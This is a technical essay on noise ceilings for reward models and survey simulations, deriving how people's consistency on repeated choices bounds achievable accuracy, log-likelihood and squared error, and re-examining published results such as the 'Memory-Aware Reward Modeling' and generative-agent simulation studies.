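# Noise ceilings for predicting human choices from how consistently people repeat them

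## What a noise ceiling is

A noise ceiling is the best expected score any model could reach when predicting data that vary from one measurement to the next. Neuroscientists use the term for models of brain activity, because two recordings of the same person looking at the same picture do not match exactly. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that, without a ceiling, a raw score mixes the quality of the model with the reliability of the data. People also often choose differently when they face the same two options twice, a few days apart, so even a perfect description of their tastes would mispredict some of their choices.

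The difficulty matters for reward models, which score options and turn differences in score into predicted choice probabilities. Developers of AI assistants fit these models to people's comparisons of two replies, then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 73% of the choices in a set that was not used to fit it. Nobody can observe the true reward, so nobody can judge that figure by checking the model's scores against it. The other 27% may be choices that a better model would have predicted or choices that no model could have predicted.

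Figures of this size are common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two replies to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored personal details and one without. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model judge that wasn't trained on the task. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same reply in 68.0% of them.

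### From scores to choice probabilities

Call the two replies in a comparison A and B. The reward model gives each a score, r, and passes the difference through the logistic function:

m = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The result, m, is the model's predicted probability that the person picks A. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of 1.10 for A gives 0.75, and a lead of 2.94 gives 0.95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

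The model's prediction, m, estimates the choice probability, p, which is the chance that a given person picks A in a given comparison. Researchers can't observe p, only which option the person picks, so they score m against choices. They set some comparisons aside before fitting, because a flexible model can memorise random quirks of the data it is fitted to.

Held-out accuracy is the share of those reserved choices in which the person took the option the model rated more likely. Held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A prediction of 0.75 for A scores −0.29 if the person picks A and −1.39 if the person picks B, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores −0.69. Accuracy treats predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, whereas log-likelihood gives the second a higher score when it is right and a much lower one when it is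 wrong.

Self-agreement (A in formulas) is the share of repeat pairs in which the person chooses the same option both times. A repeat pair is two choices by one person on the same comparison at different times. Self-agreement can be calculated without a model.

### A small example

For example, a test set might contain three equally common kinds of comparison. In clear comparisons, one reply is plainly better and people pick it with probability 0.95. In leaning comparisons, people pick the favored reply with probability 0.75, and in toss-ups they pick each reply with probability 0.5. We assume for now that these probabilities are the same for everyone and that each choice is independent.

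The best anyone can do is to name the likelier reply every time. That guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so the best possible accuracy is the average of the larger numbers:

(0.95 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.733

The noise ceiling for accuracy is 73.3%. A reward model that predicts 73% of these choices is, for practical purposes, as good as any model could be, because on a test of 1,000 choices, chance alone would move even the perfect model's score by a little over one percentage point. The errors that remain at the ceiling come from irreducible noise, the variation in choices that persists when the model's inputs are held fixed. If a model scored 65% on the same test, its extra errors would come from missing structure, which is variation in p that the inputs could predict but the model does not. If every comparison in the test were clear, the ceiling would be 95%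 and a score of 73% would be poor.

In this example, people repeat their own choices only 67.7% of the time. This is below the ceiling because one earlier choice is a noisy guide to the next. A model can therefore predict people's choices more accurately than their own earlier choices do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports such a result, with 72.8% accuracy for its model and 68.0% self-agreement, but the comparison is not quite fair. The paper tested its model only on preferences that participants had marked as strong, and for those the repeat rate was 73.9% (34 of 46). With so few repeats, the standard error is more than six points, and the ceiling could easily be well above the model's score.

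Rankings of models become unstable when the models score close to a noise ceiling. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) showed this for recommender systems, which predict how users will rate films or products. Jasberg and Sizov had people rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% of the users gave constant ratings, about half gave two different ratings, and the rest gave three or more. Jasberg and Sizov then scored three recommenders against each round of ratings. Their ranking changed from round to round, and the recommender built to be optimal did not always come first.

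### Every ceiling depends on the inputs

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) separates two reasons a model can fall short. The model may miss a relationship between its inputs and the outcome, or the inputs may have little predictive power. Liang's example is a lottery that people value differently when an experimenter describes it differently. No model that takes only the prizes and their odds as inputs can predict those valuations perfectly, but one that also takes the wording might. The first problem calls for a new functional form, and the second for new measurements.

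A noise ceiling depends on the information set, meaning the inputs used to make the prediction. The toss-up example assumed that everyone is alike. Suppose instead that half of the people pick A with probability 0.9, perhaps because they like short replies, and the other half pick it with probability 0.1. A still wins half the time, so a model that receives only the two replies can do no better than 50%. A model that also receives the person's identity, or enough of their past choices to tell which half they belong to, can reach 90% on the same comparisons. This raises the overall ceiling from 73.3% to 86.7%.

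The position of replies on the screen can also raise the ceiling. If people facing a toss-up choose whichever reply appears first 70% of the time, a model that is given the order can correctly predict 70% of the toss-ups, and the overall ceiling rises to 80%.

Extra inputs never lower the ceiling, because a model can always ignore them, but they can make a particular case harder to predict. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, gives the example of a property whose listed features make a sale look almost impossible. Learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability of a sale towards one half. An input can also be useful without raising the ceiling for accuracy. Suppose people choose A over B with probability 0.95 when A appears first and 0.55 when it appears second, and both orders are equally common. The best guess is A in either order, so adding the order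 as an input leaves accuracy at 75%. It does allow more exact probabilities, which improve the log-likelihood.

Statisticians describe the same dependence by calling uncertainty "aleatoric" if it is irreducible and "epistemic" if more knowledge would remove it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) deny that the line between them is absolute. For example, two classes can overlap when plotted on one feature but separate completely when a second is added, so the apparent randomness came from a missing measurement. They also warn that more features make a model harder to fit and increase the data it needs, which matters for reward models. Giving a reward model each person's identity raises the ceiling, but the model may have only a handful of choices from which to learn what that person likes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants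 averaged fewer than ten usable judgments each, and the researchers tested the model on people absent from its training data. Instead of each user's identity, they gave the model the user's stored memories as an extra input.

Yan and Rahal (2025) take this argument furthest in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They divide the gap between a prediction and the truth by source. Some of it comes from a model that only approximates the true relationship, some from poor measurement of the outcome, and some from features that researchers measured badly or never collected. Better research could shrink all of these. Only the error that would remain is aleatoric, and nobody can measure it because nobody knows which data or methods will exist later. They conclude that researchers cannot know whether they have reached the practical ceiling of accuracy, and that "irreducible" always needs the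 qualifier "given this information".

That conclusion rules out a ceiling over everything anyone might ever measure, but it allows one for a limited set of information. If a person faces the same comparison twice and chooses differently, no function of the person and the comparison alone can predict both choices. Repeat pairs can therefore support a ceiling for predictions based only on that information, but they don't show what other data, such as brain scans or diaries, might add.

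What counts as noise then depends on what the experimenter keeps constant between the two occasions. For brain recordings, Maier and colleagues define the signal as the expected response given everything that stays fixed within a trial, and noise as the remainder. In choice experiments, the order of the options may change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were, then saw some of the pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. In such a design, any bias towards the response on one side would look like inconsistency, although a model that received the order could predict it. Experimenters also usually shuffle the sequence of questions, which could make people look noisier than they are. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) tested this for gambles in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent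 with themselves but not expected value* and found that repeating the questions in a matched order had no effect.

The highest ceiling is not always the relevant one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They distinguish this from choices that follow surface wording or presentation order, which they think a reward model should not learn. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses reward models.) A developer who shares that view should leave presentation order out of the information set and accept the lower ceiling. Including it is still a useful check on the data, because it shows how much of the apparent noise comes from the display.

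### Where the method came from

Researchers studying hearing and vision developed the practice of asking twice to measure noise. David Green examined the consistency of listeners' judgments in 1964, and Arthur Burgess and Barbara Colborne did the same for vision in 1988. In what psychologists now call the double-pass method, an observer tries to detect a faint signal in random noise in a series of trials, then later repeats the same trials. The noise is identical on both passes, so any change in the observer's answers must come from the observer. Burgess and Colborne estimated this internal noise from the share of answers that were correct and the share that were the same on both passes. They put it at about three quarters of the size of the noise in the stimulus. Researchers still use this inference; *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory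 tuning* applies it to the effect of brain rhythms on perception.

In *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012) applied the method, previously used in perception, to language. In a lexical decision task, people say whether a string of letters is a word. Researchers had tended to treat a "yes" to a real word as proof that the person recognised it. The data came from 39 participants in a large Dutch study that repeated its first block of 500 strings as its fiftieth. Most participants saw the two blocks several weeks and more than 20,000 trials apart, so memory of their earlier answers probably had little effect. Diependaele and colleagues estimated that even an optimal model could account for only 83–91% of the responses. Consistency dropped to near 50% for rare words.

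Vision researchers had meanwhile begun to use repeated judgments to grade models as well as observers. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* fitted models to responses to 3,000 images and had five observers judge 1,000 others twice. The better models agreed with the observers almost as often as the observers agreed with themselves, with median gaps of about two percentage points or less. The study treats self-agreement as an upper bound on a model's performance, but that bound is too low for accuracy. In the small example above, a model with 67.7% accuracy would match people's self-agreement and still have more than five points to gain.

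Other fields came to study repeated questions independently. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the concern in survey research to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. He suspected that many respondents had no stable opinion to report. In the study of economic choice, Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences* credits Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment as the first to report the pattern. Tversky presented ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with decoy questions in between, and a large fraction of his subjects gave different answers to the same question. Designers of recommender systems coined their own term, the "magic barrier", after finding that users were inconsistent when they rated the same films again.

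Preference learning for AI adopted the idea late, and mostly uses it to check annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

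## How often people repeat themselves and the best achievable accuracy

Self-agreement limits the accuracy ceiling to a range. If people match their own earlier choices 70% of the time, the ceiling for a model that accounts for both the person and the comparison is between 70% and about 82%, depending on how the noise is spread across comparisons.

### The range that self-agreement allows

Suppose a person facing one comparison picks the first reply with probability p, independently each time. They pick it twice with probability p² and pick the other reply twice with probability (1 − p)², so their expected self-agreement is

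A = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p, written max(p, 1 − p). When p is 0.75, self-agreement is 62.5% and the best possible accuracy is 75%.

The difference arises because the person's earlier choice is their less likely one a quarter of the time, and a prediction that copies it will then usually be wrong.

A test set mixes comparisons with different values of p. Let d = |2p − 1| measure how far a comparison leans, from 0 for a toss-up to 1 for a certain choice. On each comparison, self-agreement is (1 + d²)/2 and the best accuracy is (1 + d)/2. Averaging over the test set, and writing C for the accuracy ceiling, gives

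2A − 1 = mean of d²

2C − 1 = mean of d

Since d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, and so A cannot exceed C. The mean of d also cannot exceed the square root of the mean of d², because a variance cannot be negative. Together these facts give the range:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals self-agreement when every comparison is either a certain choice or a 50/50 choice. It reaches the upper end of its range when people's preferences are equally strong in every comparison, whichever reply they favor.

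| Self-agreement (lower end) | Upper end | Mixture at the lower end | Mixture at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 20% certain, 80% toss-ups | all split 72–28 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 40% certain, 60% toss-ups | all split 82–18 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 60% certain, 40% toss-ups | all split 89–11 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 80% certain, 20% toss-ups | all split 95–5 |

The range of possible ceilings is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when self-agreement is 62.5%. In the earlier example of clear, leaning and toss-up comparisons, self-agreement was 67.7%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 67.7% to 79.7%. The true ceiling, 73.3%, is near the middle of that range.

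Peter Neri and Dennis Levi gave these bounds for vision experiments in 2006. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* (2015), Neri used them to judge whether a model of an observer left anything unexplained. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart had proved the same inequality in 1967 for nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar known one. With unlimited data, the neighbour is nearly identical to the new item, so its label works like an earlier answer to the same question. Cover and Hart showed that this method's error rate is at least the lowest possible error rate, E, and at most 2E(1 − E). Substituting 1 − A for the method's error rate and 1 − C for E gives the range above.

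Asking a third time doesn't narrow the range for the best achievable accuracy. With two options, the chance of three identical answers is 1 − 3p(1 − p), which self-agreement already determines, so a third round only reduces sampling error. A fourth round does narrow the range, because the share of comparisons with four identical answers also gives the mean of d⁴. In the running example, 42% of comparisons would get four identical answers, which narrows the range from 67.7–79.7% to 71.5–77.2%.

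These results assume that the choices are independent and that p stays fixed, but memory and drift can violate these assumptions. The upper end of the range still holds for a model that doesn't know who is choosing, because removing inputs cannot raise the ceiling. The lower end may not hold for such a model. In the earlier case of two equal groups with opposite tastes, self-agreement is 82%, but the ceiling for a model that sees only the replies is 50%.

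### A reward model that looks finished

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on 291 strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% rate (34 of 46) at which people repeated such preferences. But self-agreement of 73.9% is compatible with a ceiling of up to 84.6%, so the model may have as much as 11.8 percentage points left to gain.

How close the model appears to be to the best achievable accuracy depends on whether the endpoint is 73.9% or 84.6%. Always choosing the reply written without stored memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. From that baseline, the model has covered 94% of the distance to 73.9% but only 60% of the distance to 84.6%. Participants tended to prefer the reply with memories when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 had written the pair, and the one without when Gemini 3.1 Pro had. A rule based only on those tendencies would have matched about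 64% of the same choices, and from that higher baseline the model has covered a smaller share of either distance.

The estimate of self-agreement is also very imprecise. With 46 repeat pairs, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 60% to 84%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 60% to 91%. The interval is also too narrow, because only ten people supplied the 46 pairs, and one unusually careless or decisive participant could move the result by several points. The ten who returned may not resemble the 87 whose judgments the researchers kept. Measuring self-agreement to within five points would take about 300 repeat pairs if all were independent, and more if each person contributed several.

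Ties may also have lowered the measured self-agreement. Participants answered on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and the retest counted a success only if they preferred the same reply both times. Someone who first called one reply much better and later called the two about the same may therefore have been counted as disagreeing with themselves. The model's test set contained only strong preferences, so it had no ties. If four of the 12 failures were ties, excluding them would give self-agreement of 34 out of 42, or 81%, and raise the upper end to 89%.

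Selecting strong preferences creates a subtler mismatch. The researchers grouped the repeat pairs by the strength of the first judgment, but the second could be of any strength, so the two choices in a pair don't share the same p and the range no longer applies. Suppose a person asked many times would call reply A much better 30% of the time and slightly better 40% of the time, and reply B slightly better 25% of the time and much better 5% of the time. Six out of seven strong judgments would favor reply A, so a model could predict 86% of them. But a repeat would favor the same reply as a strong first judgment only 64% of the time. From that figure, the formula gives an upper end of 77%, well below the true ceiling of 86%.

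However, the ceiling for this reward model might be lower than for a model with detailed information about each participant, and could even be below 73.9%. Its inputs were the query, nine retrieved memories and the two replies, which it reduced to about a dozen features such as length, number of headings and relevance of the memories. Two people with the same query and the same nine memories could still want different answers.

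So the closeness of 72.8% to 73.9% is weak evidence that the model is near its ceiling. The researchers left "slightly better" judgments out of the test because people repeated only 17 of 29 of them (58.6%). This was a poor reason to exclude them, because even if that rate is accurate, a model could predict up to 71% of such choices.

### Dividing accuracy by self-agreement

Some researchers score a model relative to how often people repeat their own answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then asked a language model to use each transcript to answer surveys as that person would. The participants took the same surveys twice, two weeks apart. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the simulations matched 68.85% of participants' answers, and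 participants repeated 81.25% of their own. Their normalised accuracy, which is the first figure divided by the second, averaged 0.85.

The result is widely cited. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports it as 85% of participants' own test-retest consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research program on AI copies of people's personalities, repeats it with a warning that it is "not a raw agreement rate". That warning is useful, but the ratio is also a problem because it can exceed 1.

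A perfect predictor scores C/A, which exceeds 1 unless every question is certain or an even split. In the running example, the score is 0.733/0.677, or 1.08. With two options, the highest possible ratio is 1.21, which occurs when every comparison splits 71–29. A perfect imitator, which answers at random with exactly the person's own probabilities, would score 1 because it would match the person's answers as often as the person repeats them. A predictor can score higher by always giving the likeliest answer.

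Models have exceeded benchmarks of this kind. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested whether vision models and ten human observers make errors on the same items when grouping visual elements. Its human ceiling was the average score between pairs of observers, which was 0.489 on a scale where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance. The strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59. This ceiling measures agreement between people rather than self-agreement, but it has a similar problem. The paper notes that models were compared with the average of all ten observers, which could be easier to match than one noisy individual.

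A normalised accuracy of 1 also doesn't mean that a model is complete. Completeness is the share of the gap in error between a naive baseline and the best possible rule that a model closes. In the running example, a model with a normalised accuracy of 1 would have a completeness of only 76%, with a coin flip as the baseline. Normalised accuracy has no such baseline, so even a coin flip scores 0.74.

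Applying the range to Park and colleagues' survey requires a version for more than two options. With K options, the chance of repeating an answer is the sum of the squared probabilities, and the best accuracy is the largest of them. Call the largest probability q. For a given q, a person repeats themselves least often when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options. Self-agreement on that question is then q² + (1 − q)²/(K − 1). Solving for q, and averaging over questions as before, gives

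A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √((K − 1)(KA − 1))) / K

With K = 2, this is the earlier formula. The ceiling is now at the lower end of its range when people are certain or choose evenly among some of the options and never pick the rest. More options raise the upper end. With self-agreement of 60%, the ceiling can be as high as 72% with two options and 77% with five. It cannot exceed the square root of A for any number of options.

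The survey questions had 3.70 options on average. When self-agreement is 81.25%, the number of options barely changes the upper end of the range for the ceiling, which is 89.5% with two options and 90.1% with an unlimited number. The simulations' accuracy was therefore between 76% and 85% of the ceiling, and the published ratio is the highest figure in that range. The simulations achieved between 66% and 77% of the possible improvement over random guessing, which would match 27% of answers.

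Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and no interview, had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, which corresponds to about 58% of answers correct. Adding the interview closed between a third and a half of the gap between that figure and the ceiling, which is a real gain but leaves much more to explain than one might infer from "85%".

Park and colleagues have since revised the paper under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a check on 200 participants, simulations built from both interviews and survey answers matched 73% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 80% of their own when asked again. With self-agreement of 80%, the ceiling could be as high as 89%, so the gap between the simulations and the best achievable accuracy could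 be as much as 16 points, rather than seven.

The revision also shows why a ratio needs a baseline. Participants played five economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the sample average for everyone, which was off by 0.28. The ratios alone would suggest moderate success, because the predictions correlated with participants' choices at between 0.45 and 0.57, and dividing by the retest correlation of 0.90 would give 0.50 to 0.63.

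The upper limit on correlations has the same problem. If a retest correlation is 0.95, a perfect predictor can correlate with a single round of answers at up to √0.95, or 0.975, because only the answers are noisy. The 2024 version divided its personality correlations by the retest correlation. It reported an average ratio of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 1.88 across participants, which shows how much such ratios can vary when each person's denominator is noisy. The revision instead uses Spearman's correction, which divides by the square root and raises the best personality result from 0.86 to 0.88.

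A ratio to human consistency makes sense when the aim is imitation. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, divided the test-retest reliability of simulated survey respondents by that of real ones. Existing methods for making the simulated respondents more varied had left them far too erratic, with reliability on one model at only 33–59% of the human level. The right target for this ratio is 1. When choosing settings, Bang and colleagues penalised ratios above 1 as well as below it, because a simulated public that never changes its answers is also unrealistic. They add that the human figure is a lower bound, since some people change their minds between surveys. Their ratio measures whether simulated people are as consistent as real ones, not whether a model predicts what any particular person will choose.

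### Why majority responses set the ceiling too high

The ceiling seems simpler to find when people answer the same question many times. For each item, researchers can calculate the share of a person's answers that match their most frequent choice. The average of these shares estimates max(p, 1 − p) directly, rather than giving a range.

This estimate is too high because chance imbalances in the responses look like preferences. If someone flips a fair coin ten times, the more common side accounts for 62% of the flips on average, although nobody could expect to predict more than 50% of them. With five flips the figure is 69%, and with two it is 75%. For two responses, the average majority share is always (1 + A)/2, which is at least as high as the upper end of the range derived above. Using it as the ceiling in the running example would give 84% instead of 73%.

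The bias comes from using the same responses to pick the favorite and to score it. It is largest for toss-ups, where the option that gets more responses is often the favorite only by chance. With ten responses, an item with p = 0.75 has an average majority share of 75.5%, and one with p = 0.95 has almost no bias. Over the three kinds of comparison in the running example, the estimated ceiling would be 77.6%.

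Scoring each response against the majority of the other nine removes this advantage, so a coin-flipper looks 50% predictable, as they should. But the majority of nine sometimes differs from the option the person actually favors, which makes this estimate slightly too low, at 72.5% in the running example. The true ceiling of 73.3% lies between the two methods' estimates, which bound it more tightly than a single repeat can.

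The same problem arises in machine learning when researchers estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, which equals one minus the accuracy ceiling. In 2023, Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed calculating it from soft labels, which give the probability of each class rather than a single judgment. If a soft label gives an item a 0.7 chance of belonging to the first of two classes, the best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time, and averaging these error rates over a dataset gives the Bayes error. Researchers often get soft labels by averaging several people's judgments, which introduces the same bias as in the coin-flipper example and makes the estimated error too low and the estimated ceiling too high.

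In *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved an upper limit on the bias. With m verdicts per item, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m for items well away from an even split, but only to 1/√m for items close to an even split. Doubling the number of verdicts therefore halves the limit for clear items and cuts it by about 30% for near-even ones.

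Their result makes a large difference when classes are well separated. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each, the earlier theory limited the bias only to 0.557, which is more than the highest Bayes error possible with two classes. Ushio and colleagues reduced the limit to 0.00276, relying on an existing model that was wrong on only 0.05% of the photographs. Preferences are much noisier. With ten responses per comparison and a best possible error of up to 27%, their formula limits the bias only to about 38 percentage points. The actual bias would usually be far smaller, but the guarantee alone is too loose to set a ceiling for a reward model.

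Soft labels can also have errors that more verdicts won't fix. The soft labels for CIFAR-10 came from people who saw shrunken photographs, whereas the original labels came from searches for full-size ones. The soft labels were therefore more uncertain than the labels that models had to predict, and a model's error fell below the supposed minimum. A preference study could make the same mistake by measuring how often rushed annotators agree with themselves and then testing a reward model on the choices of careful ones.

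Ushio and colleagues show that soft labels can be calibrated and still give the wrong ceiling. Soft labels are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the items labelled 0.7 really belong to the first class. If people always picked the first reply in half of all comparisons and always picked the second in the rest, a soft label of 0.5 for every comparison would be perfectly calibrated, but it would put the ceiling at 50% when it is really 100%. For the same reason, a reward model's ceiling can't be estimated from its own confidence. If the model's predictions are calibrated, the average of max(m, 1 − m), where m is the predicted probability that a person picks the first reply, equals the model's expected accuracy, however much structure it misses.

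Ushio and colleagues propose isotonic calibration as a remedy. It sorts items by their soft labels and fits a non-decreasing curve to the observed verdicts. They prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as data accumulate, provided that the original soft labels put the items in the right order, even if those labels are badly overconfident or underconfident.

For preferences, people's own reports of how strongly they prefer a reply might provide such an order. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. This offers some support, but the method needs the order to hold for individual comparisons as well as on average. Using a reward model's predictions is riskier, because a model that misses structure in the preferences will put some comparisons in the wrong order.

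## The best achievable log-likelihood and squared error

Accuracy depends only on which option a model rates more likely, so it cannot distinguish an exact model from one whose probabilities are badly wrong. In the running example, p is 0.95 in clear comparisons, 0.75 in leaning ones and 0.5 in toss-ups. A reward model that predicts exactly those probabilities reaches the accuracy ceiling of 73.3%. An overconfident model that predicts 0.99, 0.95 and 0.5 also reaches it, as does an underconfident one that predicts 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, because neither ever gives a higher probability to the less likely reply.

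Two other scores, average log-likelihood and squared error, do distinguish them. Squared error, also called the Brier score, is the average of (y − m)², where y is 1 if the person picks the first reply and 0 otherwise. Lower squared error is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Log-likelihood (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 73.3% | −0.485 | 0.162 |
| Overconfident | 73.3% | −0.573 | 0.176 |
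| Timid | 73.3% | −0.612 | 0.210 |
| Always 0.5 | 50.0% | −0.693 | 0.250 |

In a leaning comparison, the favored reply should score 1.10 points higher than the other, but the overconfident model scores it 2.94 points higher. Developers who trained an assistant on those scores would reward a mild preference as though it were a strong one.

### Entropy as the limit on log-likelihood

If a person picks the first reply with probability p and the model predicts m, the expected log-likelihood of one choice is p ln m + (1 − p) ln(1 − m). This splits into two parts:

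expected log-likelihood = −h(p) − D(p, m)

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

D(p, m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

The first part, h, is the binary entropy of the choice and doesn't depend on the model. The second, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when m equals p and positive otherwise. A model therefore does best by predicting p exactly, so the noise ceiling for log-likelihood is minus the average entropy of the choices.

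Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A toss-up has an entropy of one bit. In the running example, the three kinds of comparison have entropies of 0.286, 0.811 and 1 bit, which average 0.699 bits, or 0.485 nats. The overconfident model falls about 0.09 nats short of the ceiling and the timid one about 0.13 nats. These shortfalls are the average values of D.

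### What one repeat says about entropy

Repeat pairs give a range for the average entropy, as they do for the accuracy ceiling. Let v = 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when the choice is certain and 1 when it is a toss-up. Self-agreement on one comparison is 1 − v/2, so the average of v over a test set is 2(1 − A).

Entropy is a function of v, and the shape of that function supplies the limits. Topsøe (2001), in *Bounds for Entropy and Divergence for Distributions over a Two-Element Set*, gives a series that makes the shape easy to see. With d = |2p − 1|, as in the accuracy formulas,

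h(p) = ln 2 − d²/2 − d⁴/12 − d⁶/30 − … (in nats)

Since d² is 1 − v, every subtracted term is a power of 1 − v. None of those powers ever bends downwards as v changes, so subtracting them leaves a concave curve, one that climbs steeply near v = 0 and flattens towards v = 1. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints, which here means that entropy in bits is at least v. The average of a concave function is also no higher than its value at the average. Applying both facts gives

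2(1 − A) ≤ average entropy in bits ≤ h((1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2)

with h on the right also in bits. When self-agreement is 0.8, the average entropy is between 0.40 and 0.51 bits (0.28 to 0.35 nats). In the running example, self-agreement of 67.7% gives 0.647 to 0.727 bits, around the true 0.699. For quick work, Topsøe's power bound replaces the right-hand side with [2(1 − A)]^0.72. It is slightly looser, at 0.730 bits in the running example.

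For a given level of self-agreement, the two extremes that bound the accuracy ceiling also bound the log-likelihood ceiling, but in the opposite order. A mixture of certainties and toss-ups gives the lowest accuracy ceiling and the highest log-likelihood ceiling, and equally strong preferences give the reverse. If a researcher doesn't know the spread of p, neither extreme is therefore the optimistic assumption for both measures.

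Extra repeats help more for log-likelihood than for accuracy. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that t choices per item carry information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to the power t. The entropy series contains every even power of d, so no finite number of repeats determines the average entropy exactly. But the series' coefficients shrink quickly, so the averages of d² and d⁴ are enough to narrow the range considerably. In the running example, going from two answers per comparison to four narrows it from 0.647–0.727 bits to 0.682–0.703, about a quarter of the original width. The same two extra answers only halve the range for accuracy.

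### Squared error has an exact floor

The expected squared error of a prediction also splits in two:

expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (p − m)²

The lowest achievable value is the average of p(1 − p). Two independent choices on the same comparison differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so this floor is half the rate at which people contradict themselves:

floor = (1 − A) / 2

The best achievable squared error in the running example is 0.162. Self-agreement determines this value exactly, whatever the mixture of clear and unclear comparisons, because squared error and self-agreement depend on p in the same way.

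Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) find the same contrast for classifiers in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Their example is a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone will need a cast. Either every such X-ray is ambiguous, or half plainly show a bad fracture and half plainly do not, and the model can't distinguish them. With one doctor's verdict per scan, the two situations produce identical data. With two verdicts per scan, doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the plain ones. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per item are enough to estimate the average of 4p(1 − p). Their guarantee for entropy requires about 2.6 times as many labels per item each time the tolerated error halves. In a test on photographs with at least 50 human labels each, their entropy estimates improved noticeably when they used more than two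 labels per photograph.

The three metrics compare as follows when researchers have one repeat of each choice.

| Self-agreement | Accuracy ceiling | Lowest average entropy (bits) | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60–72% | 0.80–0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 70–82% | 0.60–0.69 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 80–89% | 0.40–0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 90–95% | 0.20–0.30 | 0.05 |

The widths of the two ranges can be compared fairly as percentages of the distance from guessing to perfect prediction, which is 50 percentage points for accuracy and one bit for entropy. On that scale, the accuracy range is at most 25% wide and the entropy range at most 11%. In the running example, they are 24% and 8%. The entropy range is no longer narrower when self-agreement reaches about 90%, where both ranges are a little under 10% wide.

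Squared error has an exact floor, but it barely penalises extreme overconfidence. If p is 0.95 and the model predicts 0.9999, squared error rises by only 0.0025, while the log-likelihood falls by 0.26 nats. A developer who cares whether a reward model's scores become extreme should report both measures.

All of these figures assume that the model is given the chooser's identity. If it is given only the replies, (1 − A)/2 and 2(1 − A) are still lower limits on its squared error and entropy, but the true floors may be much higher. In the earlier case of two groups with opposite tastes, (1 − A)/2 is 0.09, but no model given only the replies can have a squared error below 0.25.

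### Estimating entropy from many repeats

Putting the observed frequencies into the entropy formula and averaging the results underestimates the entropy, even with ten or twenty answers from a person on the same comparison. This happens for the same reason that majority responses set the accuracy ceiling too high. With two answers, the error is extreme. A matching pair gives an entropy of zero and a mismatched pair gives one bit, so the average is 1 − A. In the running example, that is 0.323 bits, less than half the true value. The log-likelihood ceiling is then too high, and even a perfect model appears to fall short of it.

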